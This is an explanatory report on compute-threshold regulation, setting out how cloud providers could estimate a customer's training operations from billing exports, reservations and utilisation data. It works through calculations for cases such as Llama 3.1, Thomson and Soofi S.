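# The records cloud providers need to detect when a customer's computing passes a regulatory threshold

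## Compute thresholds and what a cloud provider can see

Some laws on artificial intelligence apply to a model only if its developer used more than a set amount of computation to train it. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, and for the largest models it takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Lawmakers use the amount of computation as a rough measure of how capable the model will be. *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, describes it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

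Many developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and sells access to the machines inside by the hour or month. The provider needs to know who rented what, and for how long, to bill its customers, so it holds evidence about training that does not come from the developer. This evidence is useful because regulators otherwise depend on the developer's own calculations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British regimes and found that none had an independent technical means of checking a reported figure.

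### From chips to operations

An operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation), is one arithmetic calculation on a chip, usually a multiplication or an addition. Floating point is a format for storing numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. The relevant chips are accelerators, which manufacturers build for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Each has a peak throughput, the most operations per second it can perform in a given number format. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip in 2023 and 2024, peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers.

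No training run keeps its chips at the peak. They wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and they stand idle while engineers restart a job that has crashed. Utilisation is the share of peak throughput that the chips actually achieve over a period. With that, the conversion is one line:

operations = number of chips × seconds × peak throughput × utilisation

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) perform 10,000 × 2,592,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold in EU law. In commercial units, the same rental is 7.2 million accelerator-hours. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator assigned to a customer for one hour, whether busy or idle.

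The provider knows the first two factors from its own business and can look up the third. The fourth depends on the customer's software, so the provider has to measure it or guess. A guess can determine whether the provider counts the rental as over the threshold. At 30% utilisation, the same rental yields 7.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

Even the third factor, the chip's peak speed, can introduce large errors. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, which implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. With the 16-bit peak of 10^15, the formula gives only about 38,000 chips. The estimate was meant as a rough illustration, but a provider that set its alert at 60,000 chips would miss a customer who reached 10^26 operations with 40,000.

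### Cumulative and capacity thresholds

A cumulative threshold is a legal threshold based on the total operations used to train a model, such as 10^25 or 10^26, while a capacity threshold is based on how much computing power a customer can use at one time. A provider can check a capacity threshold from the current state of its machines, but to check a cumulative threshold it needs records of what the customer did in previous months.

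The United States introduced a capacity threshold on 19 November 2026, in an export rule that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, or a set of linked ones, that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of nearly 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. A customer running 750 H100s at 40% utilisation would need more than a year to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

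US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a far higher capacity threshold, covering clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s would reach that capacity, and at 40% utilisation they would perform 10^26 operations in a month. So passing a capacity threshold is weak evidence about passing a threshold for total operations, and vice versa, unless the provider also knows how long the customer kept the machines.

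### The cumulative thresholds in law

Three cumulative thresholds are law in December 2026. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" above 10^25 operations. The resulting duties fall on the company that offers the model (the Act calls it the "provider", which does not mean the cloud provider), and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated to October 2026). California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, binds developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations; the count includes later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act also puts its duties on developers above 10^26, but takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. The revoked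 Executive Order 14110 also used 10^26, and its reporting duties fell on developers and, where a foreign customer did the training, on cloud providers.

None of the three laws, nor any US federal law now in force, requires a cloud provider to find out whether a customer has passed the threshold. New York's definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that only host other people's models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California came closer with SB 1047, which never became law. It would have required operators of computing clusters to apply "know your customer" checks and to be able to shut down the machines training an advanced model, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

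SB 53 has one provision that could later make cloud providers' records relevant. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify that a model falls under them. A cloud provider is an obvious candidate to verify this, at least for developers who rent their computing.

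### Five layers of provider data

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, provides the framework for working out what a provider could detect. It argues that cloud providers could act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do in the policing of money laundering. It includes companies that supply computing to their own AI teams, so that a developer could not escape oversight by calling its use internal. It also distinguishes collecting and storing records from verification, which uses those records to check a claim, such as a developer's statement that it stayed under 10^26 operations.

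Heim and colleagues sorted what a provider might know about a customer into five layers. For each layer, they assessed how much of the information providers already collect and how a customer might get around that collection. In the table, a node is a single computer, often with several accelerators, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes.

| Layer | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer alter it? |
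|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Yes, a customer can fake much of it |
| Billing | Type of hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, or not at all |
| Cluster-level | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes, to keep the service healthy | Partly, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
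| Node-level | How busy each accelerator's cores and memory are | Some do, and existing tools allow it | Partly, again probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload content | Code, data, training settings | No, providers generally cannot inspect it, by design | The customer writes all of it |

The more directly a record measures the chips' operations, the more the customer can influence it. Billing records, which list the metered quantity of each product on a customer's bill with times and account, are hard to falsify because the provider generates them from its own control systems, but they do not show how hard the chips worked. Node-level data show this, but a developer with something to hide could distort them by inserting pauses or dummy calculations, if it accepted a slower run. Node-level data are also more sensitive because, as Heim and colleagues warned, some of these measurements could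 expose details of the customer's data.

Without reliable identity records, a provider can count operations but cannot tell which customer ran them. A customer using two convincing names has two totals, each perhaps below the threshold. Because few customers can rent computing at this scale, Heim and colleagues thought providers could examine them closely, using the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which includes finding out who ultimately owns the company.

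They rejected giving providers direct access to a workload's code and data. They looked instead to confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the processor runs the customer's program and certifies chosen facts about it while keeping the rest private. A developer might one day use this to prove how much computation a run consumed. When they wrote, nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose in commercial service.

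Heim and colleagues based the table on published privacy policies and conversations with providers, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. They acknowledged that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing use. The table is therefore a survey of the information providers hold, and nobody tested whether a provider could compute a customer's total from that information.

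Two years later, Ansari rated monitoring through billing records and similar metadata as "currently deployable". Ansari based this rating partly on Heim and colleagues' judgment that such record keeping is "highly feasible", so it is not fully independent confirmation. Ansari also noted that each provider's data cover only its own machines, not those of its competitors or any the developer owns. Ansari placed on-chip metering, in which hardware counts operations for governance purposes, at the research stage. Accelerators already have counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering by customers.

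### Theoretical and empirical budgets

Heim and colleagues introduced the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has consumed, and described two ways of doing it.

A theoretical compute budget is the number of chips assigned to the customer multiplied by the time the customer had them, the chips' peak throughput and an assumed utilisation. Billing data are enough to calculate it. An empirical compute budget replaces the assumed utilisation with measured activity. The provider reads how busy each accelerator was, ideally from hardware counters, which are tallies kept by the chip. If it cannot read those, it can use memory traffic, network traffic or power draw instead, though power is a crude guide because it does not rise in proportion to the number of operations.

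The theoretical approach is almost sufficient for a capacity threshold. This kind of threshold applies to the computing power a customer could use, so the provider can multiply the number of assigned chips by each chip's peak throughput and ignore utilisation.

Cumulative thresholds are harder to monitor. Heim and colleagues described the theoretical budget as useful mainly for setting an upper limit on what a customer could have done, but it is an upper limit only if the provider assumes 100% utilisation. If a provider assumes 34% and the customer's well-tuned software achieves 45%, the provider's estimate will be only about 7.6 × 10^25 operations when the customer's true total reaches 10^26, and the provider will miss the crossing. To avoid missing any customer, a provider has to calculate how many operations the customer could have performed if every assigned chip had run at its peak.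 This upper bound will produce false alarms because it overstates actual use. In the earlier example of 10,000 H100s, it is 2.6 × 10^25 operations, two and a half times the actual number.

Better measurement narrows that gap, but each cumulative threshold in law applies to a single model, while a provider's records are organized by customer. A customer could use the same chips for one large training run, a series of small experiments, or running a finished model for the public. Unless the provider can also tell what kind of work the chips were doing, even a perfect count of a customer's operations gives only an upper limit on the computing that went into any one model.

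Heim and colleagues recommended that providers estimate a customer's rate of computing as well as the total. A developer could train part of a model with one provider and then move it to another, so that the total at each stayed below the threshold. The rate at which the customer used chips might still reveal the training run.

To detect when a customer's cumulative computing crosses the threshold, a provider thus needs data good enough to distinguish a customer who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations from one who only rented many chips. It must also keep enough of that data to add up the operations in a run that lasted months. Which layer of data is enough, and what must the provider keep to use it?

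## The EU threshold and what must be counted

A provider has to know which operations count toward the threshold before it can choose which records to keep. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains what to count toward the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

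The threshold has not changed, despite a year of pressure to change it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to anything. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, and in September *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, so a provider that recorded only which customers had passed 10^25 might have to start its records again.

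### What goes into the total

As a general rule, a developer counts all the computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run, the first stage, in which it learns general abilities from a huge body of data. Any later training by the same developer, such as fine-tuning for a particular task, belongs to the same model, even after release.

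The computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, also counts unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes computation for data the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the computation for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. Failed data-generation experiments and exploratory research that leads to more efficient training do not count, because they improve the model only through what people learned from them.

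The guidelines have no explicit rule for a pre-training run that the developer abandons. Under the general rule, whether its computation counts should depend on what happened to the weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. If the developer deleted them and started again, the computation doesn't count, because the new run uses nothing from the failed one except what the engineers learned. If the second run started from weights saved during the first, the computation up to that save counts.

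Running a finished model for the public does not count either. *Beyond Training* compared existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes an obligation for this kind of use.

### Two methods and a 30% margin

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate the total. One of them, the hardware-based method, converts chips to operations the same way a cloud provider would. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

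The architecture-based method ignores the chips and works from the design of the model. For a large language model of the standard kind, in which every parameter (another word for a weight) takes part in processing every token, the formula is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The six comes from the two passes of training. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass calculates how to adjust the parameters and takes about four. Training a model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. A cloud provider cannot normally use this formula, because the parameter and token counts are part of the workload's content.

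Developers can use any method as long as they document their assumptions and, in their own best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25, and any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 leaves open whether the model crossed the threshold. A wrong guess about utilisation can cause an error larger than 30%. If a developer assumes 40% utilisation and the chips achieve 55%, the true total is 37.5% higher than the reported one.

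Under the guidelines, every operation also counts equally, whatever its number format. But a chip's peak speed depends on the format, so anyone using the hardware-based method has to know which format the training used.

### The Thomson calculation

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) includes a calculation that follows the Commission's annex step by step. Thomson Reuters, the news and legal information company, built the Thomson models by further training two openly available Qwen models. The larger Thomson model, Thomson-1.0-Large, was built from Qwen3.5-397B and took about three weeks to train on Nvidia B200 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

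The model went through three kinds of training. Continued pre-training used 200 billion tokens of further text. Preference training used pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produced answers and learned from their scores, while a separate group of 32 chips ran the scoring models. The table combines some rows of the original calculation.

| Stage | Chips | Accelerator-hours | Operations at peak | Assumed utilisation | Estimated operations |
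|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 36,337 | 2.94 × 10^23 | 85% | 2.50 × 10^23 |
| Preference training, two rounds | 64 | 1,002 | 0.08 × 10^23 | 66% | 0.05 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning, round 1 | 240 | 15,360 | 1.24 × 10^23 | 35% | 0.43 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning, round 2 | 256 | 35,144 | 2.85 × 10^23 | 56% | 1.60 × 10^23 |
| Total | | 87,842 | 7.12 × 10^23 | 65% on average | 4.6 × 10^23 |

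The same accelerator-hours thus give three different answers, depending on utilisation:

- At full peak: 87,842 × 3,600 × 2.25 × 10^15 ≈ 7.1 × 10^23
- At the stage-by-stage rates: 4.6 × 10^23
- At a flat 30%: 7.1 × 10^23 × 0.3 ≈ 2.1 × 10^23

All three are far below 10^25, so nothing legal depends on the choice here, but the highest is more than three times the lowest.

The stage-by-stage rates are limited evidence, because Chen and colleagues measured them while training the smaller Thomson model and then applied them to the larger one. The smaller model was simple to spread across chips, but for the larger one the engineers divided the layers into eight successive groups and split each text across sixteen chips, which makes chips spend more time waiting for one another. Even on the smaller model, the rate for the second round of reinforcement learning varied by 19 percentage points either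 side of its 56% average.

The 85% rate for continued pre-training is the most doubtful. Chen and colleagues cite the architecture-based formula as a cross-check but do not calculate the result. Qwen3.5-397B uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, and the formula counts only these active parameters for a model of this type. That gives 6 × 17 billion × 200 billion, or about 2.0 × 10^22 operations, which is a twelfth of the 2.5 × 10^23 in the table and implies a utilisation of 7%. The formula leaves out some of the work of relating each token to earlier ones, but with texts of 8,192 tokens this is far too small to explain the gap. Most likely, 85% was the share of time the chips were busy, which can be high even when they are performing few operations. Using the formula for this one stage would halve the model's total, to about 2.3 × 10^23.

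A careful developer that followed the official method and had full access to its own systems probably produced an estimate well outside the 30% margin. The estimate was too high, which is safer for a regulator than one that is too low. A cloud provider relying on the same kind of reading could make the same mistake.

### Starting from another company's model

Chen and colleagues counted only Thomson Reuters' own training, and left out the much longer training that produced Qwen3.5-397B. Under the European Commission's annex, developers should also count the training that produced any existing weights they build into a model, for example by starting from them. On a literal reading, Qwen's training belongs in Thomson's total. Under the formula, a model with 17 billion active parameters would need to train on about 98 trillion tokens to reach 10^25. Thomson might well stay below the threshold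 even with Qwen's training included, but that depends on how many tokens Qwen was trained on, which only its developer knows for certain.

The guidelines have separate rules for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a developer's duties if its modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model that was already classed as "with systemic risk", the class the AI Act regulates most strictly, and a third of 10^23 for any other model. The Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose above 10^23. Thomson's 4.6 × 10^23 would exceed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

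If a customer modifies a systemic-risk model enough to pass the one-third test, the modified model automatically counts as a systemic-risk model too. For an original trained with just over 10^25 operations, a modification using about 3.4 × 10^24 would be enough. An alert set at 10^25 would miss this modification, and the provider could not set a lower alert precisely unless it knew which model the customer had started from.

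### Which rules a provider could apply

The table lists the counting rules in the European Commission's annex and what a cloud provider could do with each one using only its own records. It assumes that the provider knows which chips the customer had and when.

| Computation | Does it count? | Could the provider apply the rule alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with different numbers of chips | Yes, added together | Yes, from allocation records |
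| Operations in different number formats | Yes, all equally | Partly; it has to know the format to choose the right peak |
| Pre-training and later training of one model | Yes | No, it cannot tell which jobs fed the same model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes | No, this looks like ordinary use of a finished model |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No | No, it does not know what the customer published |
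| Training behind weights that the developer merged or started from | Yes | No, and the training may have happened elsewhere |
| Tests of the model's abilities and safety | No | No, it cannot see the purpose of a job |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | No, the developer has to say what it discarded |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one | No | No, it looks like any other training |
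| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No | No, for the same reason |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | No, the chip performs them like any others |

The provider can fully apply only the first rule on its own. For most of the others, it would need to know what a job was for and what happened to the result. Technical methods for telling training from other uses could help with some of this, but they would not show whether a successful training run contributed to the released model.

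A provider's total can be higher or lower than the legal total. If the provider ignores the exclusions, it counts tests, experiments and auxiliary models, so its total is too high. Its total can be too low because the rules also include work that may have taken place elsewhere, such as generating synthetic data with another provider or the training behind borrowed weights. The peak total for all of a customer's chips is a reliable upper limit on what the customer computed with that provider, but the legal total for the customer's model could be higher.

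The Thomson project shows how large the first kind of error could be. Chen and colleagues had up to 368 B200s during three months of development. A customer that held all of them for 90 days would have about 795,000 accelerator-hours on its account, nine times the number in the final calculation for the larger model. Some of the experiments would have looked much like the final run. In one, the team trained with four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and four amounts of text, the largest of which was 200 billion tokens, the same as in the final run.

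Thomson Reuters could separate these runs because it kept its own catalogue, which linked each dataset and saved model to the job that produced it and to every job that later used it. The company could use the catalogue to find all the earlier training runs behind a released model, which is almost exactly what the counting rules require. But the catalogue belonged to the customer, which kept it on a different cloud from the rented chips.

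Even developers who publish their hours decide for themselves what to count. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 53,000 accelerator-hours for the stages that led to the released model. It leaves out discarded runs, retries and experiments, which is broadly in line with the EU's rules. It also leaves out the hours spent running models for translation, which the EU would count if the translations were private training data. For one stage, it counts the full time the cluster was assigned, including startup and recovery from failures. A provider comparing its own logs with the published total would need to know what was left out and how that stage was measured before treating any difference as an error.

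### Why the developer makes the estimate

The EU makes developers responsible for calculating training compute mainly because of timing. A recital in the AI Act, which the European Commission quotes, states that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". Developers can therefore tell in advance whether a model will pass the threshold, and the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, they have two weeks to notify the Commission, reporting the figure to two significant digits and explaining how they calculated it. If the estimate is lower, they must keep monitoring the model's computation and notify the Commission if it later passes the threshold. A cloud provider's usage records would arrive too late for the initial estimate, and the table above gives good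 reason to think the provider could not do the calculation properly.

The provider could still check the developer's reported total, which is worth doing because a developer that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to choose low assumptions. The provider can calculate the operations at peak from its own records, then divide the reported total by that number to get the utilisation the report implies.

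Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 operations and its provider's records show a peak total of 2.5 × 10^25. The implied utilisation is 36%, which is normal. If the records show 9 × 10^25, the implied utilisation is 10%. This would be a reason to ask for the developer's logs, but it would not prove the report false, because the developer may have used most of the chips for something else or run them inefficiently, as the Thomson figures suggest can happen. If the records show only 6 × 10^24, some of the training must have taken place elsewhere.

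The check is easiest when one provider hosted the whole run, as with *Soofi S*, a German and English model. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), its developers used up to 512 B200s on Deutsche Telekom's cloud in Munich between 24 March and 13 May 2026, for about 253,000 accelerator-hours. Deutsche Telekom could compare those dates and hours with its own records and calculate the most computing the customer could have done. All 512 chips running for the full 50 days would provide about 614,000 accelerator-hours, or 5 × 10^24 operations at the 16-bit peak, which is half the EU threshold. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, which puts the maximum just under 10^25, so the provider could only barely rule out a crossing if the customer used 8-bit numbers.

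For a developer that rents chips, the "upfront allocation" in the recital is usually a reservation or contract with a cloud provider. The provider may therefore have evidence, before training starts, that a customer is planning a run of this size.

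## Invoices and reservations as an upper bound

A customer planning a large training run usually reserves the chips in advance and is invoiced for them later. The reservation and the invoice both list the amount of hardware and the length of time, which is enough to calculate the maximum number of operations the customer could have performed.

### What a billing export contains

Large cloud providers let customers download a billing export, an itemised bill in which each row covers one product over a short period. Amazon Web Services describes the columns of its export in *Line item details*, and Google Cloud describes its own in *Structure of Detailed data export*. The columns that matter for counting operations are similar in both exports.

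| Information | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Product code, plus a usage type that names the machine and region | A code for one item in the price list |
| Quantity | Usage amount | Usage amount and its unit |
| Time | Start and end | Start and end of an hourly window |
| Customer | The account that used the product | Billing account and project |
| Location | Availability zone | Region and zone |
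| Individual machine | An ID, if the customer asks for it | Resource name or global identifier |
| Price | Rate and cost, before and after discounts | List price, negotiated price and credits |

Microsoft publishes a similar file for its Azure cloud. A common format, FOCUS, gives the columns the same names whichever provider issued the bill. Google Cloud's *Structure of FOCUS data export* explains how to get Google's data in this format.

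The standard columns don't give the number of accelerators or their speed, so the provider needs a lookup table that lists both for every product. For example, AWS's p5.48xlarge machine has eight H100s, so one hour on it is eight accelerator-hours, or at most 2.8 × 10^19 16-bit operations. The similarly named p5.4xlarge has a single H100, so a provider that counted machines instead of chips could be wrong by a factor of eight.

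Once the provider has this table, it can add up the rows for each customer. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) told the US Department of Commerce that providers bill by the chip-hour and can therefore easily calculate the maximum operations available to each customer. They also noted that customers do not usually share an accelerator, so the provider rarely has to divide one chip's hours between two bills.

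### Why money does not convert

An alert set at a fixed amount of spending can become inaccurate as prices change. Heim and Egan estimated in 2023 that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million on rented H100s, assuming $5 per accelerator-hour and 40% utilisation. In June 2025, Techstrong.it reported that AWS had cut its prices for several types of GPU machine, including some with H100s, by up to 45%. With the full 45% cut, the same run would cost about $193 million, and a provider with an alert at $350 million would miss it. Prices can also rise. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported an increase for AWS's short-term GPU reservations.

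Large customers also negotiate discounts, and Google's export shows both the list price and the price the customer pays. Credits and refunds also complicate the bill. Google can issue a goodwill credit, which lowers the bill without changing the number of operations. It can also correct a wrong usage figure, in which case it must also correct its count of operations.

When customers prepay, their monthly spending may not match their monthly computing. AWS's Capacity Blocks let customers reserve GPU machines for AI work for a fixed period. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, the price depends on supply and demand at the time of purchase, and the customer pays all of it up front. If the reservation starts in a later month, the payment and the use appear on different bills. The rows for the time used then show no charge except for a premium operating system, if the customer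 chose one. Someone who added up spending by month would see a large payment in a month with no training, and little or no spending in the month when the training ran.

AWS's longer-term Reserved Instances similarly show an hourly rate of zero for covered use. AWS also lets a customer share a Capacity Block with other accounts in its organisation, so one account can pay for the reservation while others run the machines.

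The metered quantity does not have these problems, although it includes time when the chips did no training. OVHcloud's *AI Training* explains that the French provider starts charging for a job while it is still allocating the chips and downloading the customer's software. Customers also pay for machines they deliberately leave idle. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 machines, each with eight B200s, where 60 machines did the training and three were spares. The metered accelerator-hours therefore exceed the time spent training, which is harmless in an upper bound.

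### Reservations

A reservation lets the provider calculate the upper bound before the customer has used any chips. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* states that customers can book up to eight weeks ahead and cannot cancel. A block can contain up to 64 machines, and the accounts in one organisation can together reserve up to 256 for any date, or 2,048 accelerators if each machine has eight H100s.

At their 16-bit peak, 2,048 H100s would take about 57 days to perform 10^25 operations and 571 days to perform 10^26. At 40% utilisation, they would take 143 days and nearly four years. A customer could therefore pass the EU threshold with these reservations alone, but anyone training a model with 10^26 operations on H100s would almost certainly want a larger cluster.

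Heim and Egan wrote in 2023 that customers who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider, and that providers often designed the largest clusters for a particular customer. The provider's sales staff would then know about a possible threshold crossing months before it showed up in billing records. The contract may also be the only record that lists the hardware, since a custom cluster may not have a product code from the public price list.

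Customers may not use everything they reserve. AWS (2025) announced that its billing export would label the rows for reservations as reserved, used or unused, hour by hour and machine by machine. A provider can subtract the unused hours to get a tighter upper bound. But a machine that is switched on counts as used even if its accelerators are idle, so the provider can still learn little about utilisation from the remaining hours.

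### The thresholds in accelerator-hours

To compare a bill with a legal threshold, the provider can turn the usual conversion around:

accelerator-hours = threshold ÷ (peak throughput × utilisation × 3,600)

NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, and 1,979 trillion in FP8, an 8-bit format. The table uses these figures for the H100 and the 16-bit peaks from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) for the other chips. Hours are in millions.

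| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion per second) | 10^25 at 16-bit peak | 10^26 at 16-bit peak | 10^26 at 34% of 16-bit peak | 10^26 at 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 8.9 | 89 | 262 | No FP8 support |
| H100 or H200 | 989 | 2.8 | 28 | 83 | 14 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 1.2 | 12 | 36 | 6.2 |

The same threshold can therefore equal anything from 6 million to 262 million accelerator-hours, so a provider cannot set one limit in hours for all its chips. If a customer changes chips during a run, the provider has to convert each chip type's hours to operations separately and add the results.

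The table can also be used to check two published estimates of the hardware needed for 10^26 operations. Heim and Egan estimated 48,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation. That is 69 million hours and 9.8 × 10^25 operations, which is consistent with the 16-bit peak. The later estimate by Heim and colleagues is inconsistent with that peak, because it gives 60,000 H100s where about 38,000 would be enough. It comes to 130 million hours instead of the table's 83 million, so a provider that used it as a limit would miss every customer that crossed the threshold using between 83 million and 130 million hours.

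### Screening at peak

Suppose a customer rents 16,384 H100s for 120 days. The customer is billed for 47 million accelerator-hours, which is 1.7 × 10^26 operations at the peak 16-bit rate. A single 16-bit training run that used all of those hours would have exceeded 10^26 operations only if utilisation was above about 60%.

That would be exceptionally high. *Llama 3.1* reports that when Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100s, each chip achieved 380 to 430 trillion operations per second, or 38% to 43% of the peak. Smaller runs can do better because the chips spend less time waiting for one another. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 558 trillion per second, or 56%, on a run that used 128 H100s. Even at that rate, the customer with 47 million hours would reach only 9.5 × 10^25 operations.

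A provider that screens customers by assuming their chips ran at peak would flag this customer anyway. Because no chip can exceed its peak, this method catches every crossing that took place entirely on the provider's own machines, as long as the provider attributes all the hours to the right customer. But it also flags some customers that stayed below the threshold.

An upper bound based on chip-hours would have raised a false alarm for Llama 3.1. Meta's model card, as reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. If the chips had run at their 16-bit peak for all those hours, they would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. The actual figure was 3.8 × 10^25, according to Notebookcheck, just over a third of the threshold. Dividing the actual figure by the peak figure gives a utilisation of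 35% over all the hours. This is lower than the 38% to 43% that the chips achieved while running, probably because the hours include some time lost to failures.

The model card also lists 7 million hours for a 70-billion-parameter model and 1.46 million for one with 8 billion, which brings the total to 39.3 million. Notebookcheck attributed all 39.3 million to the largest model. A cloud provider could easily make the same mistake, since the hours for all three models would be on one customer's bill.

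Lower thresholds produce false alarms too. *EngGPT2* (2026) converts the model's accelerator-hours into operations to classify it under the EU's AI Act. It multiplies the hours for each stage by the measured average speed and gets 5.7 × 10^22 operations from about 250,000 hours, which is below 10^23, the European Commission's usual line for a general-purpose model. But pre-training, which took most of the time, ran on A100s, and at the A100's peak speed 250,000 hours would be 2.8 × 10^23 operations. A provider relying on the bill would have wrongly put the model above the line, with a total five times too high.

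### The fastest number format

The examples so far use the 16-bit peak, but a bill does not show which number format the customer used. Some developers use the faster 8-bit format. For example, the B200 cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* trained a model with a mix of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers.

A provider that assumed H100s run at their 16-bit peak would clear any customer with fewer than 28 million H100-hours. But a customer with 25 million hours could still have crossed 10^26 operations if it worked in 8-bit format and achieved 56% of the 8-bit peak. Few large training runs are likely to be that efficient, but the provider would be guessing about the customer's software, which screening at peak is meant to avoid.

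To be certain of catching every crossing, the provider has to use the peak speed of the fastest format that the chip supports and that the customer could use for work that counts. On an H100, that halves the limit to 14 million hours. Nvidia's newer chips also have an even faster 4-bit format. The provider may need to add a small margin because the part of the chip that does the matrix calculations may run at a different maximum clock speed from the one used to calculate the peak, as *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) points out.

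Calculating from the 8-bit peak causes more false alarms. At that peak, the Llama 3.1 run comes to 2.2 × 10^26 operations. A provider with a limit of 14 million hours would have flagged it less than halfway through, when Meta had performed about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Any customer that trains in 16-bit format at 40% utilisation uses only 20% of the 8-bit peak, so it triggers the alert at a fifth of the threshold.

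Customers that do no training would trigger it too. A company that rents 1,000 H100s to run a finished model for the public reaches 10^25 operations every 59 days at the 8-bit peak, and 10^26 in about 19 months. If the provider never resets the count, almost every customer with a sizeable cluster will eventually pass both thresholds, but resetting it could split a long training run between two counts.

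Heim and Egan treated the peak total as a "first filter" for finding large users, and recommended warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. They expected few customers to come close to 10^26, because a run of that size would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and fewer than a dozen organisations trained at that scale. This was reasonable in 2023, but the filter is less selective at 10^25, and faster chips have made it less selective at both thresholds, since a B200 needs fewer than half as many hours as an H100 for the same computation.

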